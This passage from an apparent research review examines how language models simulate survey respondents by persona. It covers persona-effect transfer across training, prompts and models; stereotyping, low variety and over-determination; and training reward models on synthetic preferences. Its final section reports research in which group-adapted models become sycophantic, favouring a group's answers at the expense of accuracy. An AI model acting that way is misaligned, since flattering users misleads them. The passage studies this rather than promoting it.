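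log [p(A | first description) / p(B | first description)] − log [p(A | second description) / p(B | second description)]

Suppose job A has higher pay and unpredictable hours, and job B has lower pay and fixed hours. A model chooses A with a probability of 67 percent (odds of 2 to 1) for a risk-taking person and 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1) for a cautious one. The effect of risk tolerance is the difference in log odds, log 2 − log 1 = 0.69. After further training, the probability is 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) for the risk-taking person and still 50 percent for the cautious one, so the effect is log 4 − log 1 = 1.39. The gain is the ratio of the new effect to the old one, 1.39 / 0.69 = 2. A gain can also relate an attribute's effects under two prompts.

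Suppose that risk tolerance and gender each have an effect of 1 in two untrained models, S and T. Training multiplies the effect of risk tolerance by 1.1 in S and 1.8 in T, and the effect of gender by 0.9 in S and 2.2 in T. A researcher could use the multipliers from S to predict the effects in T after training. The table compares the root mean square error of this prediction with that of other predictions.

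| Prediction for model T | Risk tolerance | Gender | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Gains from S, unchanged | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Reuse: gains from S, rescaled to fit T | 2.16 | 1.76 | 0.40 |
| Shared scaling: one gain fitted to T | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Refitting: separate gains fitted to T | 1.80 | 2.20 | 0 |

Shared scaling, which uses no information from S, cuts the error from 1.02 to 0.20, while reuse cuts it to 0.40. Reuse does worse because the information from S about which attribute changes more was wrong. It reduces the error only because the researcher rescaled the borrowed gains using data from T, which showed that training roughly doubles the effects there. Without rescaling, the gains from S had an error of 1.04, slightly worse than assuming no change. The improvement from reuse could therefore be mistaken for transfer, although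 it came from calibration on the target.

The two sets of gains have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because the two gains within each model are nearly equal, so comparing the sets wouldn't reveal the problem. Zhou and colleagues used a similar example and found the same pattern in their data. Gains measured with different prompts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but only 0.15 to 0.63 after they subtracted the average gain.

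### New questions

The study covers 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and risk tolerance. One of its descriptions is "You regularly care for an elderly relative." The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its base and post-trained versions. They fitted a separate gain for each attribute and type of question, using 181 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments, and then tested these gains on 45 new questions.

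The score is the share of the squared persona effects that a prediction accounts for. Shared scaling already scored between 0.62 and 0.79, depending on the model. Separate gains raised the score by 0.031 for OLMo-3 and 0.013 for Qwen2.5. The estimated increases for the other five pairs ranged from about 0 to 0.021 and were not significant after allowing for uncertainty in the fitted gains.

Training therefore changes more than the overall strength of the effects, at least in these two pairs. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three question types. The practical benefit of separate gains is small, though, with the typical error for OLMo-3 falling by about 4 percent.

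These tests are also easier than predicting a model's answers to new questions from scratch, because every prediction starts from the effects that the researchers measured in the base model on the same questions. Only the relationship between the two versions of the model carries over to the new questions.

### New models

Applying the gains fitted on each of the seven pairs to every other pair gives 42 transfers. Even after rescaling to fit the target pair, the transferred gains predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of the 42, and significantly worse in 29. The clearest case is OLMo-3, where refitting its own gains improved on shared scaling by 3.1 points, but gains from the other pairs scored 1.8 points below shared scaling on average.

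The researchers also tried a more flexible form of reuse, which adjusts both the average of the borrowed gains and how much they vary between attributes. This method can drop the borrowed pattern when it doesn't help. It removed the significant losses, but the median improvement over shared scaling was only 0.03 points, and no transfer was significantly better. Even between Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1, which share a base model, reusing patterns brought no significant improvement in either direction.

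The borrowed patterns were somewhat informative, since they usually did better than the same gains randomly reassigned to other attributes. But they didn't improve on a single multiplier fitted to the target.

The base versions of commercial models are rarely public, so the researchers also tried to predict one post-trained model's effects directly from another's. After rescaling, these predictions had a median score of 0.47, well below the score from shared scaling with the target's own base model.

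### New wording

To test rewording, the researchers replaced a prompt that asked "Which option would you choose?" with one that described a respondent in the third person and asked which option the respondent would select. In all six pairs with enough data, refitting the gains for the new prompt did significantly better than reusing the old ones, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Compared with the flexible form of reuse, refitting still did better in all six, but the difference was significant in only three.

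Other changes did less harm. When the researchers replaced only the worked examples in the prompt, the old gains still improved on shared scaling in four of the six pairs. When they changed the country, for example from Germany to India, the old gains remained useful in all five models tested. That experiment covered only 16 attributes, all about psychology, values or emotions, and every prompt was in English.

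Many users have just one post-trained model and want to know whether earlier measurements still hold after the prompt is reworded. The next table uses the same score as before to show how well effects measured with the original prompt predict those measured with the reworded one.

| Post-trained model | Old effects, unchanged | Old effects, one multiplier | Old effects, separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
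| Llama-3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu-3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

In Qwen3, rewording mostly changed the strength of the effects, so a single multiplier corrected most of the change. In OLMo-3, a single multiplier didn't help, because some attributes became more influential relative to others. Even with a separate multiplier for each attribute, 16 to 25 percent of the squared effects remained unexplained, evidently because rewording also changes how an attribute affects particular questions.

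Adding more information about the person can change an attribute's effect even more. When the researchers placed a trait inside a full profile, its effect in the base models shrank to between 2 and 10 percent of its size in a short prompt. The smaller effect doesn't mean long profiles are inaccurate, since one trait may well matter less when the prompt includes much else about the person. But a researcher can't assume an effect measured with a one-line description will be as large in a life story.

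### A more responsive model can be less accurate

All these tests compare a model's answers with its own or with those of other models, so a persona effect could hold across every change of question, wording and model and still fail to match how people in the group answer.

Suppose 55 percent of regular churchgoers and 45 percent of other people support a policy. One model gives 52 and 48 percent, and another gives 95 and 5. The second model responds far more strongly to the description, but its estimate for each group is off by 40 points.

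Zhou and colleagues looked for this problem in OpinionQA by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. In all eight comparisons, the post-trained version responded more strongly to the group in the prompt, and in six it was also further from the real answers. The largest increase in prediction error from choosing the more responsive version was 1.41 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), for Qwen2.5. By comparison, a 50-50 guess has a total error of 0.69 nats. Since the more responsive version was always the post-trained one, the comparison can't show whether responsiveness itself makes a model less accurate.

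Overconfidence caused most of the extra loss. Temperature scaling, which fits one number per model to real survey answers, reduced it to at most 0.005 nats. In the churchgoer example, dividing the log odds by about 15 would turn 95 and 5 percent into 55 and 45. But temperature scaling can't change which group has the higher figure. If the model had given 5 percent for churchgoers and 95 for everyone else, the groups would still be the wrong way round after scaling.

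The researchers selected 141 differences between groups defined by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering and living in a metropolitan area. The post-trained models got the direction right in 57 to 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 95 percent for a second sample of real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a worse result. Its simulated citizens matched the direction of 49 out of 110 differences between groups, reversed 51 and showed no difference in the other 10. Of the 39 differences larger than 5 points, they matched 14 and reversed 19.

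### What to measure again

After changing only the worked examples or the country, a user can often keep the old pattern of effects and re-estimate its overall strength. After rewording the prompt or switching to another model, even one built on the same base, it is safer to measure the effect of each attribute again.

Measuring the gains again requires enough questions. With only eight questions per attribute, fully refitted gains did worse than reused ones in every setting tested, because the estimates were too noisy. Pulling the new gains towards the old ones reduced this problem. With 64 questions per attribute, this method had a better median score than either form of reuse in all 12 settings. Pulling the new gains towards a single shared gain worked about as well, so the old pattern added little. Measuring 64 questions per attribute took about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models,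 which is a lot of computation but requires no human respondents. These results are for changes of prompt, and nobody has tested how many questions a change of model would require.

Accuracy needs a separate check against real answers. Fitting the temperature on 32 questions with known group answers worked almost as well as fitting it on 84. A fitted temperature also worked well on other waves of the same survey, but using the base model's temperature after post-training added about 0.04 nats to the error for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The temperature therefore needs refitting when the model changes. The direction of group differences needs its own check because changing the temperature cannot correct it.

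None of these transfers involves a new group. The researchers held out questions, prompts and models, but they had measured every attribute in both the old and the new setting. They came closest to testing an unseen group when they tried to update some attributes after a change of prompt by measuring only the others. In the two models tested, neither of the main methods they tried did better than a single multiplier. The 57 attributes include caring for a relative and a person's daily schedule, but the main tests varied one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether a model's answers for shift workers who care for a parent would survive a change of wording.

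## When do synthetic perspectives become stereotypes?

A model's answers for a group can stay consistent however the prompt is worded and still be stereotypes. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, one reply dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border, although eyesight has little to do with the question.

Output that fits a common belief about a group can be accurate. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that 90 percent of Fortune 500 executives were men in 2024, so a simulation in which half are women would be less accurate. A simulation in which most US pharmacists are men would also be inaccurate, because 60 percent are now women. Only a comparison with real people can distinguish these cases, and it can reveal four different errors.

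| Error | What goes wrong | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Out-group portrayal | The model answers as outsiders imagine the group | Compare its answers with those of members and those of outsiders imitating members |
| Too little variety | Simulated members of a group give much the same answer | Compare the spread of answers within the simulated and real groups |
| Over-determination | Group membership explains more of people's answers than in reality | Compare the share of variation that lies between groups |
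| Erasure | An identity in the description has too little effect | Compare how adding the identity changes simulated and real answers |

The collapse of combined descriptions is a form of erasure, and race and religion are the identities that models drop too often.

### Too different and too alike at once

In an imaginary town, half the residents rent their homes and half own them. In a survey, they rate a plan for new flats from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and a researcher simulates the same survey with a language model.

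| Share giving each rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real renters | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 |
| Real homeowners | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.85 |
| Simulated renters | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 3.60 |
| Simulated homeowners | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 2.40 |

The simulated groups are 1.2 points apart on average, four times the real difference of 0.3. The people within each simulated group are also too alike. The variance within a group (the average squared distance from the group's mean) is 0.24, compared with 1.43 in the real groups.

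The usual measure of over-determination is eta-squared (η²), the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if group membership accounts for none of the variance in people's answers and 1 if it accounts for all of it. With two groups of equal size, the variance between them is the square of half the difference between their averages.

Real town: 0.15² / (0.15² + 1.43) = 1.6 percent

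Simulated town: 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.24) = 60 percent

Either mistake alone would have raised η². Too little variety within the groups would have raised it to 9 percent, and the exaggerated difference between them would have raised it to 20 percent. A high η² therefore shows that something is wrong with the simulated groups, but a researcher has to check the averages and the spread separately to find out what.

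### Members and their imitators

Testing for out-group portrayal requires responses from both members and outsiders of each group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, recruited 3,200 people in the United States, with 100 members and 100 outsiders for each of 16 identities. The identities were three races (Black, White and Asian), three genders (women, men and non-binary people), four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and three groups defined by disability (impaired vision, attention deficit disorder and no disability). Members answered as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would.

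The researchers then asked four models to "speak from the perspective of" each identity and collected 100 answers to each question. The models, all from 2023, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Others were about political topics on which the groups differ, such as immigration or healthcare. In a third type of task, participants reworded complaints in a positive way or judged whether messages were toxic.

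Both the people and the models answered in free text. The researchers removed phrases such as "as a woman" and compared the answers in six ways. Four measures calculated the distance to either the average human answer or the closest one, using either word overlap or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The other two used five-point ratings, for example of how hard an answer makes life in America seem. People rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers.

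For the question about life in America, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions for each group, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for both people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The toxicity and rewording tasks showed no such pattern, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

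Two details in the appendices weaken this result. For many groups, the answers of real members and outsiders did not differ significantly, so being closer to one set of answers than the other may mean little. The researchers also suspected that some participants had used a language model to write their answers, and checked the samples for four identities. For women, they flagged 8 of the 100 outsiders and no members. For non-binary people, they flagged 6 outsiders and 2 members. For men and Millennials, they flagged more members than outsiders. They kept the flagged answers because they could not filter out such answers reliably.

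A few pasted answers could make the outsiders' sample resemble model output for reasons unrelated to how outsiders imagine the group. Measures based on the closest human answer are especially vulnerable, because one pasted text could be the closest match for many generated ones. This problem could explain part of the result for women and non-binary people. The researchers did not check the samples for White people or people with impaired vision, so it is unclear whether the strongest results have the same weakness.

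The evidence that models' answers vary too little is stronger. Wang and colleagues measured variety by the share of rare words and phrases, the average distance between embeddings, their total variance, and the number of different ratings. All four models gave less varied answers than real group members on nearly every measure and for nearly every group. For example, models often wrote about being non-binary in terms of the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while a real participant wrote about using both "he" and "they".

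A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five possible ratings. The classifier may be partly responsible, because its prompt contained examples only for ratings 1, 3 and 5. But the text measures, which don't depend on those ratings, also suggest limited variety in the answers.

Later work has found the same lack of variety, which *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls a consistent finding of the field. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested hypotheses registered before the human data were collected, and found that simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. Their answers still predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group divisions tested. A model can therefore roughly reproduce the differences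 between groups while making the members of each group far too similar.

Models may also portray some groups as more uniform than others. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) reports this bias and compares it to one psychologists have found in people.

### When the identity crowds out the question

Generated text can also be a caricature, in which a group's supposed characteristics dominate the answer. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced the standard measure. It defines a caricature as text that is both recognisable as the group's (individuation) and overstates what sets the group apart (exaggeration).

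The researchers had GPT-4 write online comments and answer interview questions as 15 personas, including a neutral "person". For each persona and topic, they compared three sets of 100 texts: the persona on the topic, the neutral "person" on the same topic, and the persona with no topic.

To measure individuation, they trained a classifier to distinguish the persona's texts from the neutral person's. An accuracy of 50 percent would mean that the texts were indistinguishable. To measure exaggeration, they found the words that separate the persona's texts without a topic from the neutral person's texts on the topic. These words define a line in the space of embeddings, with the persona at one end and the topic at the other. The score is

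(c(persona on topic) − c(neutral on topic)) / (c(persona, no topic) − c(neutral on topic))

where c is the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and that line. If the three values are 0.3 for the persona on the topic, 0.1 for the neutral person and 0.5 for the persona with no topic, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A score near 0 means that the persona writes about the topic as anyone would, and a score near 1 means that the topic has almost disappeared.

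In the online comments, the personas with the highest exaggeration scores were non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative. When GPT-4 wrote as a non-binary person about computers and electronics, for example, its comments were mostly about identity. Scores were higher for general, uncontroversial topics such as health than for specific questions, perhaps because a general topic gives the model little to write about besides the persona's identity.

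The method is easy to apply because it needs no human answers, and *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people, has adopted it as a benchmark task. But without human answers, it can't show how often real non-binary people mention their identity when they discuss computers. It can also miss stereotypes. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no set topic, one comment praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet women had some of the lowest exaggeration scores. A high individuation score may also just reflect a lack of variety. The classifier recognised every persona more than 95 percent of the time in the interviews, where the answers varied less than the online comments did.

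### Identity as destiny

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured over-determination in survey answers. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B the demographic profiles of real respondents, and asked 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The General Social Survey profiles had seven attributes, including political views, and the World Values Survey profiles had five, including country. One prompt asked for a single answer and another for the probability of each option.

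Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 percent of the real variation and up to 67 percent of the simulated variation. Across all questions and groups, the median difference between the model's η² (the share of variation explained) and the human η² was positive for every model and prompt. Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't treat answers as points on a scale, gave similar results.

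Most of these medians are small, however, and sampling noise could account for much of them. The human η² comes from the full surveys, but the models' η² comes from about 100 respondents per question. If n people fall into k groups, η² will average (k − 1) / (n − 1) even when the groups don't differ. For 100 people in seven political categories, that is about 6 percent. The medians for the American survey were between 3 and 10 percentage points. The results for gender roles and banks are much too large for sampling noise to explain, but the typical question provides weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Cramér's V is also too high in small samples.

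The same problem affects the paper's estimates of practical harm. Chen and colleagues imagine a team that uses synthetic respondents to find the group most likely to hold an attitude. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the single-answer prompt, the median difference between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey, and the team would pick the wrong group half the time. But a sample of 100 real people could mislead the team too. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges from 13 to 24 percent across the seven political categories. With 14 people in each category, chance alone would typically produce a difference of nearly 30 points.

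Simulations can greatly exaggerate the differences between groups. On whether the government should provide for people, real education groups in the World Values Survey differed by less than 5 points, while simulated ones differed by 74.

Even when models exaggerate differences, a profile may not help them predict individuals. On the American survey, the best model only tied with a lookup table that gives the most common real answer among people with similar demographics. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Exact matching favours the most common answer, but the models also did worse when the researchers scored the probabilities the models gave to people's real answers. Even so, the models' stated probabilities closely matched the overall distribution of answers in the American survey.

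Over-determination may affect more than demographics. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports that, in simulated answers, belief in misinformation is linked more strongly to attitudes and less strongly to social networks than in human answers.

### Which findings conflict?

Some studies find simulated groups too different, and others find them too similar. Most of this disagreement disappears once we separate differences between groups from variety within them.

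| Study | Task and readout | Attribute | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Free text | 16 identities | Variety within groups | Too little |
| Chen and colleagues | Survey, one answer or stated probabilities | Politics, country and others | Share of variation between groups | Too large |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models | Free text matched to options | Party, ideology, income, religion | Difference between groups | 70% of the real one |
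| Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-trained models | Free text matched to options | Party, ideology, income, religion | Difference between groups | About twice the real one |
| Robbani | Survey, letter probabilities | Age groups, in one example | Difference between groups | 1.7 points instead of 11 |
| Cao and colleagues | Survey, letter probabilities | Country | Variation between countries | Too small |

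Chen and colleagues write that models do not flatten groups, while Wang and colleagues write that they do. Chen and colleagues use "flatten" to mean erasing the differences between groups, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to mean making the members of one group too alike. Both can be right, because a model can keep groups distinct while understating the variety within each.

The results from Grief-Albert and colleagues differ because of post-training, since the questions and the readout were the same. Robbani's result, from a small base model, fits the pattern.

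The findings on race also seem to conflict, but they come from different kinds of prompts. Racial personas were among the most caricatured in GPT-4's online comments when the prompt named only race, but models often drop race when a description combines it with another identity. Dropping one identity could even cause the over-determination of another. If a model reads a profile with seven attributes and uses only political views, those views will explain nearly all the variation in its answers. Nobody has tested whether this is why politics matters so much in the simulated American answers.

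Using the World Values Survey, Cao and colleagues found too little variation between countries, while Chen and colleagues found that country explains too much of the variation. Differences in how the studies read out answers, together with a lack of variety within countries, might reconcile these findings, but so might sampling noise. Chen and colleagues had about 90 simulated respondents per question. If these came from 20 countries, country would appear to explain about 21 percent of the variation by chance alone. Cao and colleagues' result is more reliable here because they compared whole answer distributions and did not depend on a small sample of simulated people.

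### Where the errors come from

Wang and colleagues trace out-group portrayal to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write about healthcare or football, so a model seldom learns that a text is by a blind person, for example. The words "blind person" appear mostly in texts about blind people, many written by sighted people. A prompt that names the group may therefore produce what others write about that group.

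This would explain why the effect was strong for people with impaired vision and non-binary people, whom outsiders often discuss, and for White people, who rarely mention being White. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing which groups were affected, and they did not examine any training text. Their experiment with names is a better test. A name such as Darnell Pierre often appears beside text that its owner wrote, so using one in the prompt should produce answers more like those of group members. It usually did for Black men and women, though not on every model, and the benefit was less clear for White men and women. This fits the explanation, but a name might also help just by drawing less attention to race.

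They attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely text. This argument is less convincing, because predicting text well requires a model to match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose 60 percent of a group says yes and 40 percent says no. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives 90 and 10 percent has a loss of 0.98. The training objective therefore penalises too little variety, although a model may still fail to learn the right variety for a small group.

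Post-training is a more likely cause. Anthis and colleagues suggest that when a user mentions a demographic group, a model can get better ratings by guessing what the typical member would like. If most raters from that group prefer one answer, always giving it raises the model's ratings. In the comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-training made replies more alike, which supports a role for post-training but doesn't show that the reward for guessing is responsible. Testing that would require training two copies of a model on the same ratings, one with the raters' demographics in the prompts and one without.

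The base versions of the two open models tested already dropped race and religion, so post-training can't be the only cause. Greater capability doesn't necessarily help either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the role of demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### What each remedy fixes

Using names in prompts is meant to correct out-group portrayal, but it works only for identities a name can signal, so it can't be used for blindness, for example. Names also carry other associations. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which Americans assumed that people with typically African American names were poorer and more likely to have a criminal record. Names reduced stereotyped wording in the prompt-format experiments but did not reliably improve survey answers.

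Interviews address the problem more directly by giving the model a group member's own words. Anthis and colleagues describe a study in which each prompt contained a long interview with one of 1,052 Americans. The model predicted their survey answers 85 percent as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier did, and the largest gaps in accuracy between demographic groups shrank. This method can't be used for a group that nobody has interviewed.

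Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more common, but it did not make GPT-4's answers as varied in meaning as human answers. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.4, the model's answers became incoherent. They contained as many rare words and phrases as human answers, but only because many were nonsense. Base models give more varied answers but can be harder to prompt, and Anthis and colleagues report mixed results for their accuracy.

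Writing several perspectives per group seems to do better, since it brought Demographic Pluralism's answers closer to those of matching real people. It is less clear that it reduces over-determination. In the town with the new flats, restoring the full variety within each group without moving the averages would lower η² from 60 to 20 percent, but the groups would still be four times too far apart. The perspectives would also have to disagree in the way real members do. Several versions of an outsider's cliché would not provide that disagreement, and none of them would mention an identity that the model ignores.

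In the study by Chen and colleagues, asking for probabilities instead of a single answer greatly improved the match with the whole population but had no consistent effect on over-determination. On the World Values Survey, the median excess in η² fell from 0.136 to 0.054 for Llama-3.3-70B and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 0.107 to 0.103). On the American survey, it rose from 0.081 to 0.104 for Sonnet.

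To reduce caricature in free text, Cheng and colleagues recommend using more specific topics. They generated comments about health at five levels of detail, and caricature decreased as the topic became more specific. This takes no extra work, but it doesn't help a researcher whose question is general.

Some users only want a wide range of responses, for example to find problems with a new product. Wang and colleagues found that these users don't need to name a race, gender or disability. The researchers compared these attributes with personality types, political leanings, star signs and short random personas ("I have a cat named George"). In every model, some alternative produced at least as wide a range as the sensitive attributes did, and random personas usually produced the widest. Even star signs can widen the range, so a wide range is not evidence that the answers resemble those of any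 real group.

None of these remedies has solved erasure, and neither have instructions to combine both identities.

### Harm that accuracy would not remove

A false portrayal of a group can spread stereotypes and lead to bad decisions. Wang and colleagues argue that replacing people with models can do harm even when the portrayal is correct.

Their first concern is speaking for others. Relatives and carers have often spoken on behalf of autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. Sighted researchers have put on blindfolds to study blindness instead of working with blind people. In such cases, outsiders got things wrong and also took over a role that belonged to the people concerned. A more accurate model would correct the errors but would still speak in those people's place.

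A second concern is that naming an identity in every prompt presents it as a fixed trait that explains what people think, which *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also lists as a mistake. And if predictions become cheap, asking people may start to seem an unnecessary expense, even on matters they have a right to decide for themselves.

Pollsters also speak for millions of people they never interview, but a poll gives members of the group a chance to answer, and its results depend on what they choose. The comparison with polling is stronger when a model supplements human participants. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be reasonable for pilot studies, for research that would otherwise cost too much, or when the material would distress participants. They consider it most harmful for questions such as what it is like to be a woman in America,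 where an answer has authority because a woman gave it.

In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues likewise distinguish invalid results from injustice to groups as sources of knowledge. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 74 percent of surveyed shift workers who care for a parent want schedules published two weeks ahead. Some of them might have said in an interview that they would rather be able to swap shifts at an hour's notice, which the survey didn't ask about.

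## Can synthetic perspectives be used to train or judge other models?

Synthetic perspectives that misstate what a group thinks can mislead readers of a survey report. If developers train a model on the same perspectives, the mistake can also change the model's answers to people who never see the perspectives.

Suppose a company wants its assistant to serve shift workers who care for a parent. One of these workers asks what to request from a manager who is redesigning the rota. Reply A suggests asking for schedules two weeks ahead, and reply B suggests asking for the right to swap shifts at an hour's notice. Most real members of the group like both ideas, but 60 percent would prefer B because parents fall ill without warning. The company doesn't know which reply the group prefers, so it simulates the group.

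1. *Write a perspective.* A model writes, "With Mum to look after, I need to know my hours in advance." This is plausible, but it leaves out emergencies.

2. *Compare two replies.* The model answers as this carer and prefers A.

3. *Store a preference pair.* A program saves the user's question with A as "chosen" and B as "rejected". It discards the perspective, so nobody who inspects the pair later can see that it rests on a guess.

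4. *Train a reward model.* This model gives each reply a score r, and training fits the scores to the pairs. The usual formula makes the probability that A beats B equal to exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). If 95 of 100 simulated carers choose A, the best fit puts A's score 2.94 above B's, since log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The real carers' choices would have put it 0.41 below.

5. *Train the assistant.* The assistant learns to produce replies with high scores, so it recommends A. The reward model also scores replies to questions that no simulated carer saw, which can spread the mistake to advice about holidays or overtime.

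Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the fourth step and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. The wrong pair still pushes the assistant in the same direction.

### How a minority disappears

Preference pairs can leave out the views of part of a group even when they are built from real answers. With the method in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, all 30 pairs built for high earners from a question about worrying over bills would favour "not at all", although "a little" was almost as popular. If the pairs comparing these two answers reflected how often high earners chose each one, only about 51 percent would favour "not at all".

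Even when the pairs record the shares correctly, DPO can exaggerate the majority's preference. DPO's β setting controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. If training fits the pairs perfectly, the log odds between two replies change by the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to recommend A or B at first, and the pairs record the real carers' 60-40 split in favour of B, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. With β = 0.1, the value in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, the log odds change by 0.41/0.1, or about 4.1, and the assistant recommends B 98 percent of the time. Real training stops short of a perfect fit, so the effect will usually be weaker. But a developer who wants the assistant's answers to keep the 60-40 split needs to train on the distribution itself, as SubPOP does.

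### Synthetic users and real raters

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to produce such feedback in bulk. They generated 1,586 user profiles from US census data, added personal quirks, and collected 317,200 feedback pairs on 3,868 prompts, an average of 200 per profile. Developers can use this fixed population to compare training methods, which would be slow and expensive with people.

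Human judges checked how well language models played these simulated users. A judge can tell whether a choice fits a profile, but a stereotyped choice can fit too. To learn whether people with that profile would make the same choice, researchers have to ask them. Good results on simulated users therefore show that a training method can learn from varied preferences, but do not show that these preferences match those of the people in the census.

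Many studies give little information about whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies and found that 43 percent targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35 percent explicitly discussed representativeness. Its checklist of what researchers should report includes the intended application, the population and the source of the data.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, used ratings from real group members instead. They recruited 544 Americans in four groups, defined by party and by whether people regularly took part in religious activities. Participants rated five kinds of reply to each prompt, from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate). For each new question, the system looks up rated examples and adds them to the model's prompt, without further training.

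Most systems of this kind look for examples that resemble the new question. Spica also favours examples where group members agree with one another and each strongly prefers some replies to others. If everyone in the group rates a frank reply 5 and a refusal 1, that example is a better guide to the group's norms than one where everyone rates every reply 3. However, an example may have as few as two ratings from a group, which is very little evidence of agreement.

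New participants then rated GPT-4o's replies. The table shows how much the examples changed the ratings, compared with GPT-4o without examples.

| Group | Similar examples only | Spica |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, religious | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Democrats, not religious | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Republicans, religious | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Republicans, not religious | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Spica's benefits were more even, but they were small for a five-point scale. The difference between the two methods was significant only for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044), and Llama-3-8B barely improved. Chen and colleagues also used a different prompt format for each method. Spica's prompt showed a well-rated and a badly rated reply to each example, while the other prompt showed only the best one, so the format may account for some of the gain.

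Real ratings don't guarantee a large improvement, then, but they let members of the group decide which replies count as good. However, the method works only for groups that researchers can recruit. Chen and colleagues chose their four groups partly because the recruitment platform could supply participants from them.

### What else changes when a model learns a group's answers

Learning a group's opinions may also change how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* tested this by adapting four open models to 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. It used three methods for each model and group (a one-line description in the prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone, and DPO), which produced 156 adapted versions.

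To turn Pew's questions into conversations, another language model rewrote each one as a message from a user and wrote replies that each argued for one answer. The researchers then measured how often each version favoured its group's most common answer on up to 265 new questions. The following figures are averages of the published results over the four models for the three clearest comparisons.

| Group | Before | After DPO | Gain in points |
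|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |

The same amount of training helped some groups much more than others, but the differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance.

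The improvement was partly specific to each group, beyond a better grasp of popular opinion. On questions where two groups had different favourite answers, DPO versions chose their own group's favourite 40.6 percent of the time. Versions for the other group chose that same answer 28.0 percent of the time, and the untrained models chose it 29.1 percent of the time. The one-line description barely helped, but it said that the *user* belonged to the group and didn't ask for the group's answer, so this is a poor test of persona prompting.

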